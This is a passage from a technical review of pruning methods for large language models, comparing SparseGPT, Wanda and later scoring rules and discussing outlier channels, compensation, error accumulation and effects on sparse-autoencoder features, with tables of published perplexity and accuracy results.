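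| Model | Original perplexity | Compensation uses outlier channels | Compensation leaves them unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.47 | 7.14 | 6.80 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 6.13 | 10.54 | 9.76 |

With no compensation, the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B was 8.57. Compensation that used the outliers therefore still gave about four fifths of the possible improvement, and leaving them unchanged gave the rest. We would expect this if corrections made through outliers carry over less well to new text. But Li and colleagues explain it differently, saying that outliers make the least-squares problem numerically unstable.

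### Ill-conditioning and damping

The condition number of the input matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. When it is high, the least-squares problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that a small change in the calibration data can greatly change the solution. In LLaMA-2-7B, leaving out the outlier channels lowered the average condition number from 6,446 to 1,853 in the attention layers and from 420 to 123 in the feedforward layers. The calculation uses $H$, whose condition number is the square of the input matrix's. If the input matrix has a condition number of 6,446, $H$ has one of about 42 million, which is high enough that rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, with its roughly seven digits of precision, can leave no accurate digits in the solution.

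Outliers measurably worsen the conditioning, but a high condition number can make the problem look worse than it is, because part of it reflects only the scale of the channels. If one input became 60 times larger, exact least squares would make the change to its weight 60 times smaller and produce the same outputs. Scale matters when the arithmetic is imprecise or when the method adds damping, which treats all channels as if they had the same scale.

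Li and colleagues also found cases where compensation made the model much worse. When they chose the channels with FLAP, a structured pruning method that doesn't specifically keep outliers, compensation raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B from 7.26 to 13.77 at 20% pruning and from 9.45 to 52.86 at 30%. When they kept the channels with the largest activations, the same compensation lowered perplexity. They conclude that compensation works only if the pruning rule preserves outliers. This is plausible, but FLAP also removes a different share of channels from each layer, so the loss of outliers may not be the only cause.

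SparseGPT guards against instability by adding a small damping constant to the diagonal of $H$. Outliers make this constant larger, but the effect on an ordinary channel should be small. The constant would match that channel's own diagonal entry only if outliers held about 99% of the layer's total squared activations, and in the earlier rough figures six outlier channels hold about 64%.

Damping has a larger effect when a combination of ordinary channels varies very little. For a combination with 1% of an ordinary channel's squared activations, damping at 1% of an ordinary entry halves any compensation that relies on it. Damping at 3%, the level estimated earlier for a layer with six outlier channels, removes three quarters. This follows from the formula, but it may not matter much in practice, because SparseGPT works about equally well over a much wider range of damping.

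A less obvious problem is that damping restrains some updates far more than others. In the two-input neuron, SparseGPT's rule gives a constant of 18. That is much stronger than in a real layer, because the outlier is one of only two channels, but it makes the pattern easy to see:

| | Without damping | With damping |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the ordinary input's weight: new weight on the outlier | 0.1075 | 0.1075 |
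| Remove the outlier's weight: new weight on the ordinary input | 5.9 | 0.78 |

Damping penalises large changes in weights. It nearly prevents the large change to the ordinary input's weight but barely affects the tiny change to the outlier's weight, even though that tiny change can alter the output just as much on different text. Damping therefore gives little protection against corrections that rely on outliers and fail on new text. This too is an inference, and it suggests that leaving outlier weights unchanged, as Li and colleagues do, may be safer than increasing the damping.

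### Inputs that change after calibration

In *D2Prune*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the inputs of LLaMA-2-7B's tenth layer on C4 with those on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The norms of many channels changed considerably, although pruning formulas usually assume they stay the same.

Changes that scale every input equally are harmless. If every input doubled, every entry of $H$ and the error from removing each weight would quadruple, but the ranking of weights within the layer and the compensation updates would stay the same. Xiong and colleagues report that the changes in norm were nearly proportional to the original norms, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 across layers. Outliers weigh heavily in cosine similarity, though, so good agreement on a few large channels could hide worse agreement on the others.

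Their pruning method accounts for changes in inputs when it scores weights. At 70% sparsity, it gave LLaMA-2-7B a perplexity of 21.10, compared with 29.62 for SparseGPT. At 50%, the perplexities were 6.36 and 6.52. The method also updates the attention weights differently, so these gains don't isolate the effect of changing inputs.

Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, pruned Llama 3 8B to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT, using calibration text in seven languages. On English text, the model calibrated in English had a lower reconstruction error than the one calibrated in Russian (30.1 against 35.5) and a lower perplexity (14.9 against 16.1), but it scored lower on the English version of MMLU (38.5% against 48.2%).

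This reversal, averaged over five pruning runs, is an extreme case. With Wanda, calibrating in either language gave nearly the same MMLU score, as it did when Kurz and colleagues used SparseGPT on another model, Aya 23 8B. The unpruned Llama 3 8B scored only 31.4% on the same test, lower than either pruned version, so the score must depend on something besides the knowledge that survived pruning, perhaps on how the model responds to the format of the questions. Across all their comparisons, calibrating in the language of the test gave the better score about two thirds of the time, so a lower error was a useful guide on average but unreliable for any particular choice.

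The case for changing inputs is stronger when the new task differs more from the calibration text. The clearest example so far is Xu and colleagues' pruned model, which lost almost all of its programming ability after calibration on C4. Some newer methods reweight the calibration statistics to address this.

### Errors that build up across layers

Pruning one layer changes the inputs of all later ones. Suppose each block multiplies the error it receives by $a$ and adds an error $\varepsilon$ of its own. After $L$ blocks, the total is

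$$e_L = \varepsilon\,\frac{a^L - 1}{a - 1}$$

With 32 blocks and $a = 1$, this is $32\varepsilon$. With $a = 1.1$ it is about $201\varepsilon$, and the first block's error contributes 19 times as much as the last block's. A method that minimises the error of each block separately gives both errors equal weight. Real blocks don't share one fixed multiplier, but the example shows why a small local error can matter a lot if it comes early.

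Shin and colleagues corrected earlier errors by matching each block to the original model's output. With Wanda masks, this cut the accumulated error at the last block of LLaMA-7B by 62% but lowered perplexity by only 2%, from 9.02 to 8.83. Even the accumulated error is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has improved.

Wagner and colleagues tested the same choice of target on more models and found no systematic difference overall. The exception was LLaMA-3-8B, pruned in the 2:4 pattern, when they adjusted the attention and feedforward parts separately. Perplexity was 15.79 when the training did not correct earlier errors and 9.96 when it did. When they adjusted whole blocks, the corresponding perplexities were 11.14 and 10.34, and with groups of eight blocks the difference disappeared. Correcting earlier errors seems to matter most when pruning is severe and each adjusted piece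 is small.

Image networks show a more extreme case. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, found that pruning makes activations vary less, and that the loss compounds with depth. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance, only about 7% is left at the end. Restoring the variance without changing any trainable weights raised one network's accuracy from under 4.1% to 78.9%, with 80% of its weights removed. This is only an analogy for language models, because those image networks normalise with averages stored during training, so a weakened signal stays weak. RMSNorm uses the current size of each token's vector, so it would undo a uniform loss of scale.

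### Errors whose importance the layer can't reveal

A layer's reconstruction error does not account for how later layers use its output. Attention sinks are a likely example. After normalisation, and before the learned gains, every token's vector has the same length. In a segment of 2,048 tokens, the first token therefore supplies only about 1/2,048 of the total squared input to $W_K$, even though it receives most of the attention weight in many heads. An error in the first token's key adds little to the reconstruction error but can change the attention weights of every later token.

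Xiong and colleagues saw roughly this change in attention when they pruned LLaMA-2-7B to 80% sparsity and looked at its last layer. In the original model, a few tokens receive most of the attention. After SparseGPT updated the query, key and value matrices, the attention was spread much more evenly. Wanda, which doesn't update weights, preserved the pattern better, but errors accumulated in the outputs. Xiong and colleagues measured the flattening, but the idea that it comes from errors in the keys of sink tokens is an inference.

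The opposite mistake is also possible when a method matches the whole output of a block, including the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, a 1% error in the largest massive activation is about 26. If a typical value is 0.2, the square of that error is as large as the total squared error from changing each of the other 8.4 million values in the segment by about 4%. Training could therefore concentrate on the error in the massive activation, even though it hardly affects the next layer because normalisation removes most of the difference.

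There is some evidence against this second worry. Wagner and colleagues compared squared error with cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length and so should be less sensitive to the exact size of its largest entry. Cosine similarity gave no systematic improvement. When they adjusted LLaMA-3-8B one block at a time after 2:4 pruning, cosine similarity gave a perplexity of 11.84, worse than the 10.34 from squared error.

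### Multiple-choice tests and generated text

A pruned model's predictions may change even if its last layer's vectors stay close to the original ones. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden vectors of original and pruned models, their logits (the scores for each possible next token), and the probabilities that softmax makes from those logits. The hidden vectors and logits stayed very similar after pruning, but the probabilities changed much more.

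Suppose two tokens have logits of 10 and 9, which softmax turns into probabilities of 73% and 27%. If pruning changes the logits to 9.5 and 9.6, their cosine similarity with the original pair is still 0.998. But the probabilities are now 48% and 52%, so the second token has become the more likely one.

Such changes often do no harm in a multiple-choice test, because the test compares only a few answers and the right one may still rank first. When a model writes text, each token it chooses becomes part of its next input, so a pruned model reads its own mistakes, which ordinary calibration text does not include. He and colleagues found that the hidden vectors of the original and pruned models drifted apart gradually during generation, while their probabilities diverged sharply. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious mistake, a thousand-token answer would avoid such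 mistakes only 37% of the time.

Results from other teams also suggest that multiple-choice scores understate the damage from pruning. After Wagner and colleagues pruned Qwen2.5-14B with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, its perplexity was 243, but it still averaged 63.8% on seven short tests. Adjusting the remaining weights cut perplexity to 12.9 but raised the average only to 65.7%.

Kurz and colleagues tested whether models could write short factual answers from memory. Pruning Llama 3 8B to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT and English calibration text lowered its score on the English questions from 38.6 to 22.4. Its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell only from 52.6 to 49.8. The written answers are too short for many errors to build up, so the larger drop probably also reflects lost knowledge. Softmax and repeated generation are convincing reasons for the gap between multiple-choice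 and written answers, but they may not explain all of it.

### How much block reconstruction repairs

Reconstruction can still improve a pruned model. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, adjusting the magnitude-pruned LLaMA-7B one block at a time to match the original model lowered its perplexity from 30.25 to 9.14 and raised its average accuracy from 46.9% to 54.7%. Perplexity got worse only when they went on to adjust pairs of blocks, and the increase was small compared with the earlier improvement.

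SparseGPT masks are a partial exception. With them, adjusting one block at a time lowered perplexity from 9.67 to 9.06, but accuracy also fell, from 55.5% to 54.8%. Shin and colleagues suspect that SparseGPT has already fitted the weights so heavily to the calibration text that further fitting helps less on other tasks. The drop in accuracy is small enough that it may also be due to chance.

Wagner and colleagues' larger study supports adjusting whole blocks instead of single matrices. They pruned Qwen2.5-14B to 60% sparsity with Wanda and got a perplexity of 76.1 after adjusting each matrix separately, but 9.2 after adjusting each block as a whole. Matrices adjusted together can compensate for one another's errors, and the target, the block's output, includes the effect of the nonlinear steps between them. The advantage was much smaller in the largest models and almost vanished at 72 billion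 parameters.

Wagner and colleagues found no clear benefit from adjusting groups larger than one block. For LLaMA-3-8B with 2:4 sparsity, adjusting the attention and feedforward parts separately gave a perplexity of 10.2 and an accuracy of 55.2%, while adjusting groups of eight blocks gave 10.5 and 52.9%. This resembles the overfitting that Shin and colleagues found with pairs of blocks, although Wagner and colleagues used about 16 times as much calibration text. They did not see the same decline in models above 8 billion parameters.

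Adjusting blocks also makes the original mask matter less. The table gives average accuracy on seven tasks for models with 2:4 sparsity, before and after Wagner and colleagues adjusted each block.

| Model | Magnitude, before | SparseGPT, before | Magnitude, after | SparseGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.3% | 38.5% | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.3% | 52.9% | 51.3% | 55.4% |
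| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2% | 60.8% | 61.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.1% | 69.2% | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 47.5% | 51.6% | 49.0% | 53.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 49.9% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 57.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 58.9% | 62.5% | 63.1% | 63.7% |

In the Qwen models, the gap after adjustment shrinks from about four points to less than half a point. In LLaMA-2, the gap is slightly larger at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and becomes small only at 70 billion. So the choice of mask still matters for many models that people run on a single GPU.

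These results complicate the usual explanation that magnitude pruning fails because it removes small weights on outlier channels. Training the remaining weights brings the large Qwen models almost level with those pruned by SparseGPT, so the removed weights were replaceable. Other weights on the same channels, or on correlated ones, may be able to compensate for their loss. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing the weights on outlier channels before and after such training.

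Wagner and colleagues found little practical advantage in training the whole model for its real task, although this should in principle also solve the problem of local targets, because it accounts for how every error affects the final prediction. For LLaMA-3-8B at 50% sparsity, adjusting one block at a time with 2,048 samples gave a perplexity of 7.68, while training small added matrices throughout the model with 131,072 samples gave 7.70. For OPT-1.3B, full training on about 131,000 samples gave a perplexity of 15.85, slightly worse than the 15.60 from local adjustment with 1,024 samples.

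Local targets therefore seem to have little disadvantage by these measures, at least with such modest amounts of data. But Wagner and colleagues evaluated their models using WikiText perplexity and seven short tests, none of which requires a long written answer. Even after adjustment, LLaMA-3-8B with 2:4 sparsity had a perplexity of about 10.2, versus 5.8 for the original.

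## Scoring weights by their size and their input

Even when a method retrains the weights it keeps, the choice of which weights to remove still matters for smaller models. SparseGPT bases this choice on an inverse Hessian, which is slow to compute for a wide layer. Sun and colleagues found that a much simpler score works about as well. Their method, Wanda (from "weights and activations"), gives each weight the score

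$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the norm of input channel $j$ over the calibration text. In the earlier neuron with one outlier input, the weights of 0.1 and 0.5 score 6 and 0.5, so Wanda keeps the smaller one.

Wanda prunes the model in one pass, from the first layer to the last. In each layer, it measures the norm of every input channel and scores the weights. For 50% sparsity, it sets the lowest-scoring half of each row of $W$ to zero. For 2:4 sparsity, it removes the two lowest-scoring weights in each group of four. The other weights keep their original values. The pruned layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, so later norms reflect earlier pruning.

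A layer with 4,096 inputs needs 4,096 norms, whereas its Hessian has about 16.8 million entries. Computing the scores for LLaMA-7B took 0.54 seconds, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT. For LLaMA-65B it took 5.6 seconds, compared with about 23 minutes. These times exclude running the calibration text through the model, which both methods require.

### Wanda as an approximate reconstruction criterion

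Sun and colleagues derived their score from SparseGPT's, which is

$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{\big[(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{jj}}, \qquad H = XX^\top$$

where $\lambda$ is the damping constant. The first step is to set $\lambda$ to zero. The second is to drop every off-diagonal entry of $H$, which leaves a diagonal matrix with entries $\lVert X_j\rVert^2$. Inverting a diagonal matrix only inverts each entry, so the score becomes

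$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{1/\lVert X_j\rVert^2} = \big(|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2\big)^2$$

This is the square of Wanda's score, so both rank the weights the same way. Wanda is therefore also an approximate reconstruction criterion that treats the input channels as uncorrelated. Sun and colleagues compare Wanda to Optimal Brain Damage, applied to the output of one neuron at a time instead of to the loss of the whole network.

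Ignoring correlations can make the estimated error wrong in either direction. If a method removes a set $S$ of weights from a row $w$ and changes nothing else, the true error is

$$\sum_{j\in S}\sum_{k\in S} w_j\,w_k\,H_{jk}$$

and Wanda counts only the terms with $j=k$. For example, suppose two weights of 0.5 multiply inputs with norms of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Wanda's estimate for removing both is 0.5, but the true error is 0.95 because the two changes reinforce each other. If one of the weights were −0.5, they would nearly cancel and the true error would be 0.05.

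Wanda also gives up compensation, so it protects redundant outlier channels as strongly as irreplaceable ones.

### Results with and without compensation

The table gives WikiText perplexity for the LLaMA models that Sun and colleagues pruned.

| Model | Original | Magnitude, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 2:4 | Wanda, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 | 11.00 | 11.53 |
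| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.21 | 6.15 | 9.11 | 9.58 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.77 | 7.54 | 5.31 | 5.24 | 7.16 | 6.90 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 | 6.28 | 6.25 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.51 | 6.42 | 10.17 | 11.02 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.57 | 6.37 | 5.63 | 5.56 | 8.32 | 8.27 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 | 5.40 | 5.16 |

At 50% sparsity, Wanda and SparseGPT are about equal. When Sun and colleagues repeated the LLaMA-7B test with five random draws of calibration text, both methods averaged a perplexity of 7.25. With the 2:4 pattern, SparseGPT does better on the two 7-billion-parameter models and LLaMA-13B, while Wanda is slightly ahead on the rest. Accuracy over seven tasks is similarly mixed. With 2:4 sparsity, LLaMA-7B scores 50.6% after SparseGPT and 48.5% after Wanda, while LLaMA-65B scores 62.6% after SparseGPT and 62.8% after Wanda.

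To test how much Wanda loses by not compensating for removed weights, Sun and colleagues kept its masks for LLaMA-7B and updated the remaining weights as SparseGPT does. At 50% sparsity, the update raised perplexity slightly, from 7.26 to 7.32. It lowered perplexity from 11.53 to 10.89 with 2:4 sparsity, and from 84.50 to 29.65 at 70% sparsity. Compensation seems to become useful once pruning has to remove important weights.

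Wanda does a little worse than SparseGPT on OPT. At 50% sparsity, OPT-1.3B has a perplexity of 19.12 with Wanda and 17.44 with SparseGPT, and OPT-13B has 11.42 with Wanda and 11.19 with SparseGPT. Both methods are far better than magnitude pruning. Removing 20% of the weights by magnitude raised the perplexity of OPT-13B from 10.13 to about 9,000, while removing the same share with Wanda left it at 10.07.

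Wanda also needs very little calibration text. With a single sample, LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity had a perplexity of 7.46 after Wanda and 10.22 after SparseGPT. With 128 samples, both reached 7.26. We would expect this, since a channel's norm is much easier to estimate than the inverse of a large matrix, and a method that doesn't refit the weights has fewer ways to overfit.

### Comparing weights within each row

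Most earlier methods ranked all the weights in a layer together. Wanda ranks each row separately, so every output loses the same share of its weights. Sun and colleagues tested this choice on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, without updating any weights. The table gives perplexity for each score and comparison group.

| Score | Whole layer | Within each column | Within each row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 8.86 | 13.41 |
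| SparseGPT's score | 7.91 | 8.86 | 7.41 |
| Wanda's score | 7.95 | 8.86 | 7.26 |

Within a column, all three scores rank weights by magnitude alone, as SparseGPT's does when it chooses the mask one column at a time. But comparing weights within columns cuts the perplexity of magnitude pruning from 17.29 to 8.86, about 84% of the improvement Wanda achieves, and needs no calibration data. Ranking the whole layer by magnitude can remove nearly all the weights on an important input channel if they are small, while the column rule keeps half of them. This would explain the improvement, and outlier channels may account for much of it, but the experiment doesn't show which columns mattered.

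It is harder to explain why ranking within rows works better. Under Wanda's own approximation, removing the lowest-scoring weights in the whole layer minimises the layer's total error. Ranking within rows adds a constraint, so it cannot lower that approximate error, yet it lowered perplexity from 7.95 to 7.26. It also helped in every OPT and BLOOM model that Sun and colleagues tested. In OPT-2.7B, it lowered perplexity from 22.66 to 14.22.

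Sun and colleagues conclude that language models need a balanced share of weights for each output. As a rough illustration of how uneven the shares can otherwise become, suppose the scores in each row follow the positive half of a bell curve, and half of the rows have scores three times as large as the other half. Pruning 50% of the weights across the whole layer would then remove about 72% of the weights in the low-scoring rows and 28% in the others. An output with small values adds little to the squared error, but later layers may still depend on it, and a learned gain may enlarge it before it reaches them.

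The same rule didn't help image classifiers. Sun and colleagues pruned ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and DeiT-B, a transformer, and found whole-layer ranking slightly better in both, but did not test why. Because DeiT-B is a transformer, the architecture alone can't explain the difference. Outputs may differ less in scale in image models, so that whole-layer ranking doesn't remove as large a share of any one output's weights. That would fit the weaker outlier effect that Puccetti and colleagues found in an image model, but confirming it would require comparing the rows directly. Wanda's score still beat magnitude in both classifiers, especially at 70% and 80% sparsity, so measuring inputs also helps outside language models.

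### Relative importance, cosine and variance

Several later methods keep Wanda's basic form and change how it treats weights or inputs. RIA, short for Relative Importance and Activations, replaces a weight's size with its share of its row plus its share of its column. It also takes the square root of the input norm, as Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Pruning via Evolutionary Metric Search for Large Language Models*, describe:

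$$S_{ij} = \left(\frac{|W_{ij}|}{\sum_k |W_{ik}|}+\frac{|W_{ij}|}{\sum_k |W_{kj}|}\right)\lVert X_j\rVert_2^{1/2}$$

The relative terms are meant to prevent channel collapse, in which a row or column with generally small weights loses nearly all of them. Mi, Kong and colleagues (2025) compared RIA with Wanda in *ACE*. On LLaMA-7B, RIA had lower perplexity, with 7.12 against 7.26 at 50% sparsity and 11.10 against 11.53 with the 2:4 pattern. On LLaMA-2-7B at 50% sparsity, RIA's perplexity was higher, at 6.81 against 6.46. However, RIA scored 6.44 on that model with much less calibration text, so the 6.81 looks doubtful.

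ACE adds a term that Mi and colleagues designed to preserve the direction of a layer's output vector, measured by cosine similarity. The resulting score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2\cdot\frac{|W_{ij}|}{c_j}\cdot r_i$$

where $c_j$ is the root mean square of the weights in column $j$ and $r_i$ is the norm of row $i$. If a method compares weights within rows, $r_i$ has no effect. Taking the square root of what remains preserves the ranking and gives $|W_{ij}|\sqrt{\lVert X_j\rVert_2/c_j}$, which is close to RIA's score. This may be why the two perform so similarly. On LLaMA-7B, ACE's cosine score gives 7.10 at 50% sparsity and 11.07 with 2:4, both within 0.03 of RIA.

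The score's success is therefore weak evidence that direction matters. The derivation is also questionable, because it assumes that pruning does not change the length of the output vector. Removing a weight changes both the new output's dot product with the original output and the new output's length, and these two effects cancel to first order in the cosine.

ACE's other term adds the variance of the squared activations. With $x_j$ for a single activation in channel $j$, the score becomes

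$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x_j^4]+\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]+1\big)\approx |W_{ij}|\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{1-x_j^2}\right]$$

The approximation holds only if every activation is smaller than 1. Mi and colleagues say that normalisation ensures this, but RMSNorm gives each vector a root mean square of 1 before the learned gains, so at least one entry must have a magnitude of 1 or more. An outlier of 40 would make the fraction on the right negative. The inputs to the score therefore need further rescaling. Mi and colleagues also argue in their introduction that high variance should lower a weight's score, which is inconsistent with their formula, where high variance raises it.

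Even so, the variance score worked well with very short calibration sequences. Pruning half of LLaMA-7B's weights with 16-token sequences took about 30 seconds and gave a perplexity of 7.18. Wanda gave 7.89 with the same short sequences and 7.26 with full-length ones, which took about 65 seconds. At 60% sparsity on LLaMA-2-7B, however, the combined cosine and variance score gave 10.82 with short sequences, worse than the 10.04 from full-length Wanda.

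*STADE* (2025) gives a theory of why Wanda works in many common cases, and replaces the norm of an input with its standard deviation where the theory predicts that this works better. The difference could be large for outlier channels, because most of them keep the same sign and so have a mean far from zero. A channel with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5 has a root mean square of about 40.3, so using the standard deviation lowers its score by a factor of about eight. This makes sense if the layer has a bias that can replace the average contribution of a removed weight. Without a bias, the output loses that contribution.

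### Whether Wanda protects outliers too much

Sun and colleagues designed Wanda so that weights on outlier channels would be harder to remove. *BaWA* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that Wanda protects these weights too much. They report that fewer than 1% of a channel's activations can inflate its norm fivefold. Wanda then keeps too many weights on that channel and removes too many from channels without such outliers. In some layers, up to 10% of the channels lose all their weights.

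BaWA (Balanced Weight and Activation) divides each weight by the norms of its row and column and raises the input norm to a power $\theta$, which reduces the influence of outliers when $\theta$ is below 1. An automatic search on 128 segments of C4 sets the method's parameters one block at a time, which takes about 16 minutes for LLaMA2-70B.

The two papers partly discuss different outliers. If ordinary activations in a channel are about 1, 1% of them would have to be about 49 to make the norm five times larger. The outlier channels of Dettmers and colleagues are large at many more than 1% of tokens, while massive activations affect far fewer. The next table uses the rough figures from earlier to show how much larger a weight on an ordinary channel must be to match the score of a weight on each kind of channel, assuming the columns are otherwise alike.

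| Score | Outlier channel | Norm inflated fivefold by rare values | Channel with massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wanda | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| RIA, or ACE's cosine score | 5.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

BaWA gives the same factors as RIA when $\theta$ is 0.5. RIA and ACE therefore already reduce the influence of outliers, although the RIA and ACE papers present them as other kinds of improvement. All of these methods still protect outlier channels much more than magnitude pruning does, so the dispute is about how much protection is best.

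If inputs are uncorrelated and the remaining weights are not adjusted to compensate for pruning, Wanda's exponent of 1 on the input norm ranks weights correctly by squared error. A lower exponent increases the error on the calibration text. It could still give a better model, because a norm that depends on fewer than 1% of tokens is a poor guide to the channel's values at the other tokens. But if those few tokens are attention sinks, errors there can affect every later token, so reducing their influence on the score could make the model worse.

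In most published comparisons, reducing the influence of outliers helps. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report that BaWA lowered perplexity relative to Wanda by 0.57 on LLaMA-7B at 60% sparsity and by 18.11 on LLaMA-13B at 70%. On Mistral-7B with 2:4 sparsity, perplexity fell by 2.49 and average accuracy rose from 50.15% to 53.23%. They report that each of BaWA's components contributes, but the overall gains also include the effect of normalising the weights. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning* (2026) likewise describes Wanda's score as too sensitive to activation outliers, and corrects it with the variance of the weights.

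In an independent test, BaWA had a smaller advantage over Wanda, and RIA had none. In *RT-Lynx*, Cong, Tang and colleagues (2026) pruned Qwen-Image, an image-generating transformer, to 2:4 sparsity. On a measure of how much people would like the images, the original model scored 1.22, compared with 0.59 after pruning with BaWA, 0.54 with Wanda and 0.46 with RIA. Keeping the largest weights in each group resulted in a score of −0.16. RIA uses a lower exponent than Wanda but scored worse, which suggests that a lower exponent isn't always better. Image generators may have different outliers from language models, so this test can't show which exponent is best for language models.

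### Searching for a score

If the best exponent differs between models, a method could search for the whole formula. Pruner-Zero does this with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidate formulas and keeps those that give better pruned models. Liu, He and colleagues use a similar search in OptiShear to adapt the score to each model. They argue that fixed scores fail because weight distributions differ between model families and activations change with the task. In their tests, fixed scores did poorly on LLaMA-3. Such searches take much more computation than Wanda's single pass.

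In their results for Mistral-7B, magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of 7.14, slightly better than Wanda's 7.24, so even Wanda's advantage over magnitude pruning isn't universal. This is surprising because Mistral-7B was one of the models that collapsed without their massive activations. OPT-6.7B, by contrast, works without them but performs badly after magnitude pruning. How much a model depends on massive activations is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work after magnitude pruning.

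*Symmetric Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) explains theoretically why Wanda and RIA work. It also finds that directly minimising reconstruction error is suboptimal, another sign that the best mask for a layer's squared error isn't always the best for the model. The paper builds on DSnoT, a method that swaps removed and kept weights within each row using the mean and variance of the inputs. It adds relative weight importance to the rule for restoring weights, and a regularisation term that makes the choice less strict.

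### Effects on the features that sparse autoencoders find

Perplexity and accuracy don't show which internal representations survive pruning. Two 2026 studies examined this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature and want it to correspond to one recognisable concept, such as words that start with S. Such a feature usually involves many channels, unlike an outlier feature.

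Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, kept existing autoencoders fixed and pruned the models underneath them. They measure the damage to a layer's output by

$$\varepsilon^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top\big)$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights and $\Sigma$ is the layer Hessian divided by the number of tokens. This is the reconstruction error per token, which Wanda approximates better than magnitude pruning does, and SparseGPT better still. Gupte and colleagues prove that the autoencoder's root mean square error rises by at most $(1+L)\,\varepsilon$, where $L$ limits how strongly the autoencoder can amplify a change in its input. The proof gives an upper limit, so a method with a smaller $\varepsilon$ won't necessarily do less damage.

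The table gives results at 50% sparsity, averaged over layers. Cue removal measures how well switching off selected features stops a classifier from using an irrelevant cue, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession. Higher is better for both measures.

| Model and measure | Original | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, variance explained | 88.1% | 79.3% | 86.3% | 84.7% |
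| Gemma-2-2B, cue removal | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Gemma-2-9B, variance explained | 88.8% | 85.1% | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, cue removal | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.271 |

Magnitude pruning does the most damage, as the theory suggests. Wanda does better than SparseGPT on most measures for both Gemma models, although the theory suggests that SparseGPT should do the least damage, and Gupte and colleagues rank it first in parts of their discussion. SparseGPT did give Gemma-2-2B a lower perplexity than Wanda, 141 against 212. SparseGPT's weight updates may improve predictions while changing the directions that the autoencoder uses. Xiong and colleagues similarly found that Wanda preserved attention patterns better than SparseGPT did.

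Pruning damaged the features in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B most, although the error it introduced within each layer was smallest there. Gupte and colleagues infer that the damage had built up in earlier layers. When they pruned the early layers less and the later ones more, with the same average sparsity, perplexity fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT.

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained new autoencoders on the original and pruned versions of three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They counted a feature from the original model as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Gemma 2 2B at 30% sparsity, 79.4% of features survived Wanda and 21.3% survived magnitude pruning. In Llama 3.2 1B at 50% sparsity, 71.1% survived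 Wanda and 51.1% survived magnitude pruning. Llama's perplexity rose from 17.7 to 53 after Wanda and to 2,583 after magnitude pruning.

In Gemma 3 1B, Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning but produced a worse model at moderate sparsity. With 20% of the weights removed, Wanda preserved 83.9% of features and magnitude pruning preserved 73.2%, yet perplexity was 286 after Wanda and 94 after magnitude pruning. Perplexity was also higher after Wanda at 30% and 40% sparsity, although Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda was consistently better.

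An existing autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well even after pruning has severely damaged the model. At 50% sparsity, Wanda raised the perplexity of Gemma 3 1B from 64 to 34,020, but the share of variance that the model's official autoencoder failed to explain rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. Outliers may partly explain this. Gemma 3 models have extremely large massive activations, and variance depends on squared values, so a few channels could dominate the score while the rest deteriorate.

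Borobia and colleagues found that rare features survive pruning much better than common ones. In Gemma 3 1B at 30% sparsity, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived magnitude pruning, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. With Wanda, the figures were 85.2% and 35.1%. The researchers suggest that common features are easier to damage because they depend on weights with many other uses.

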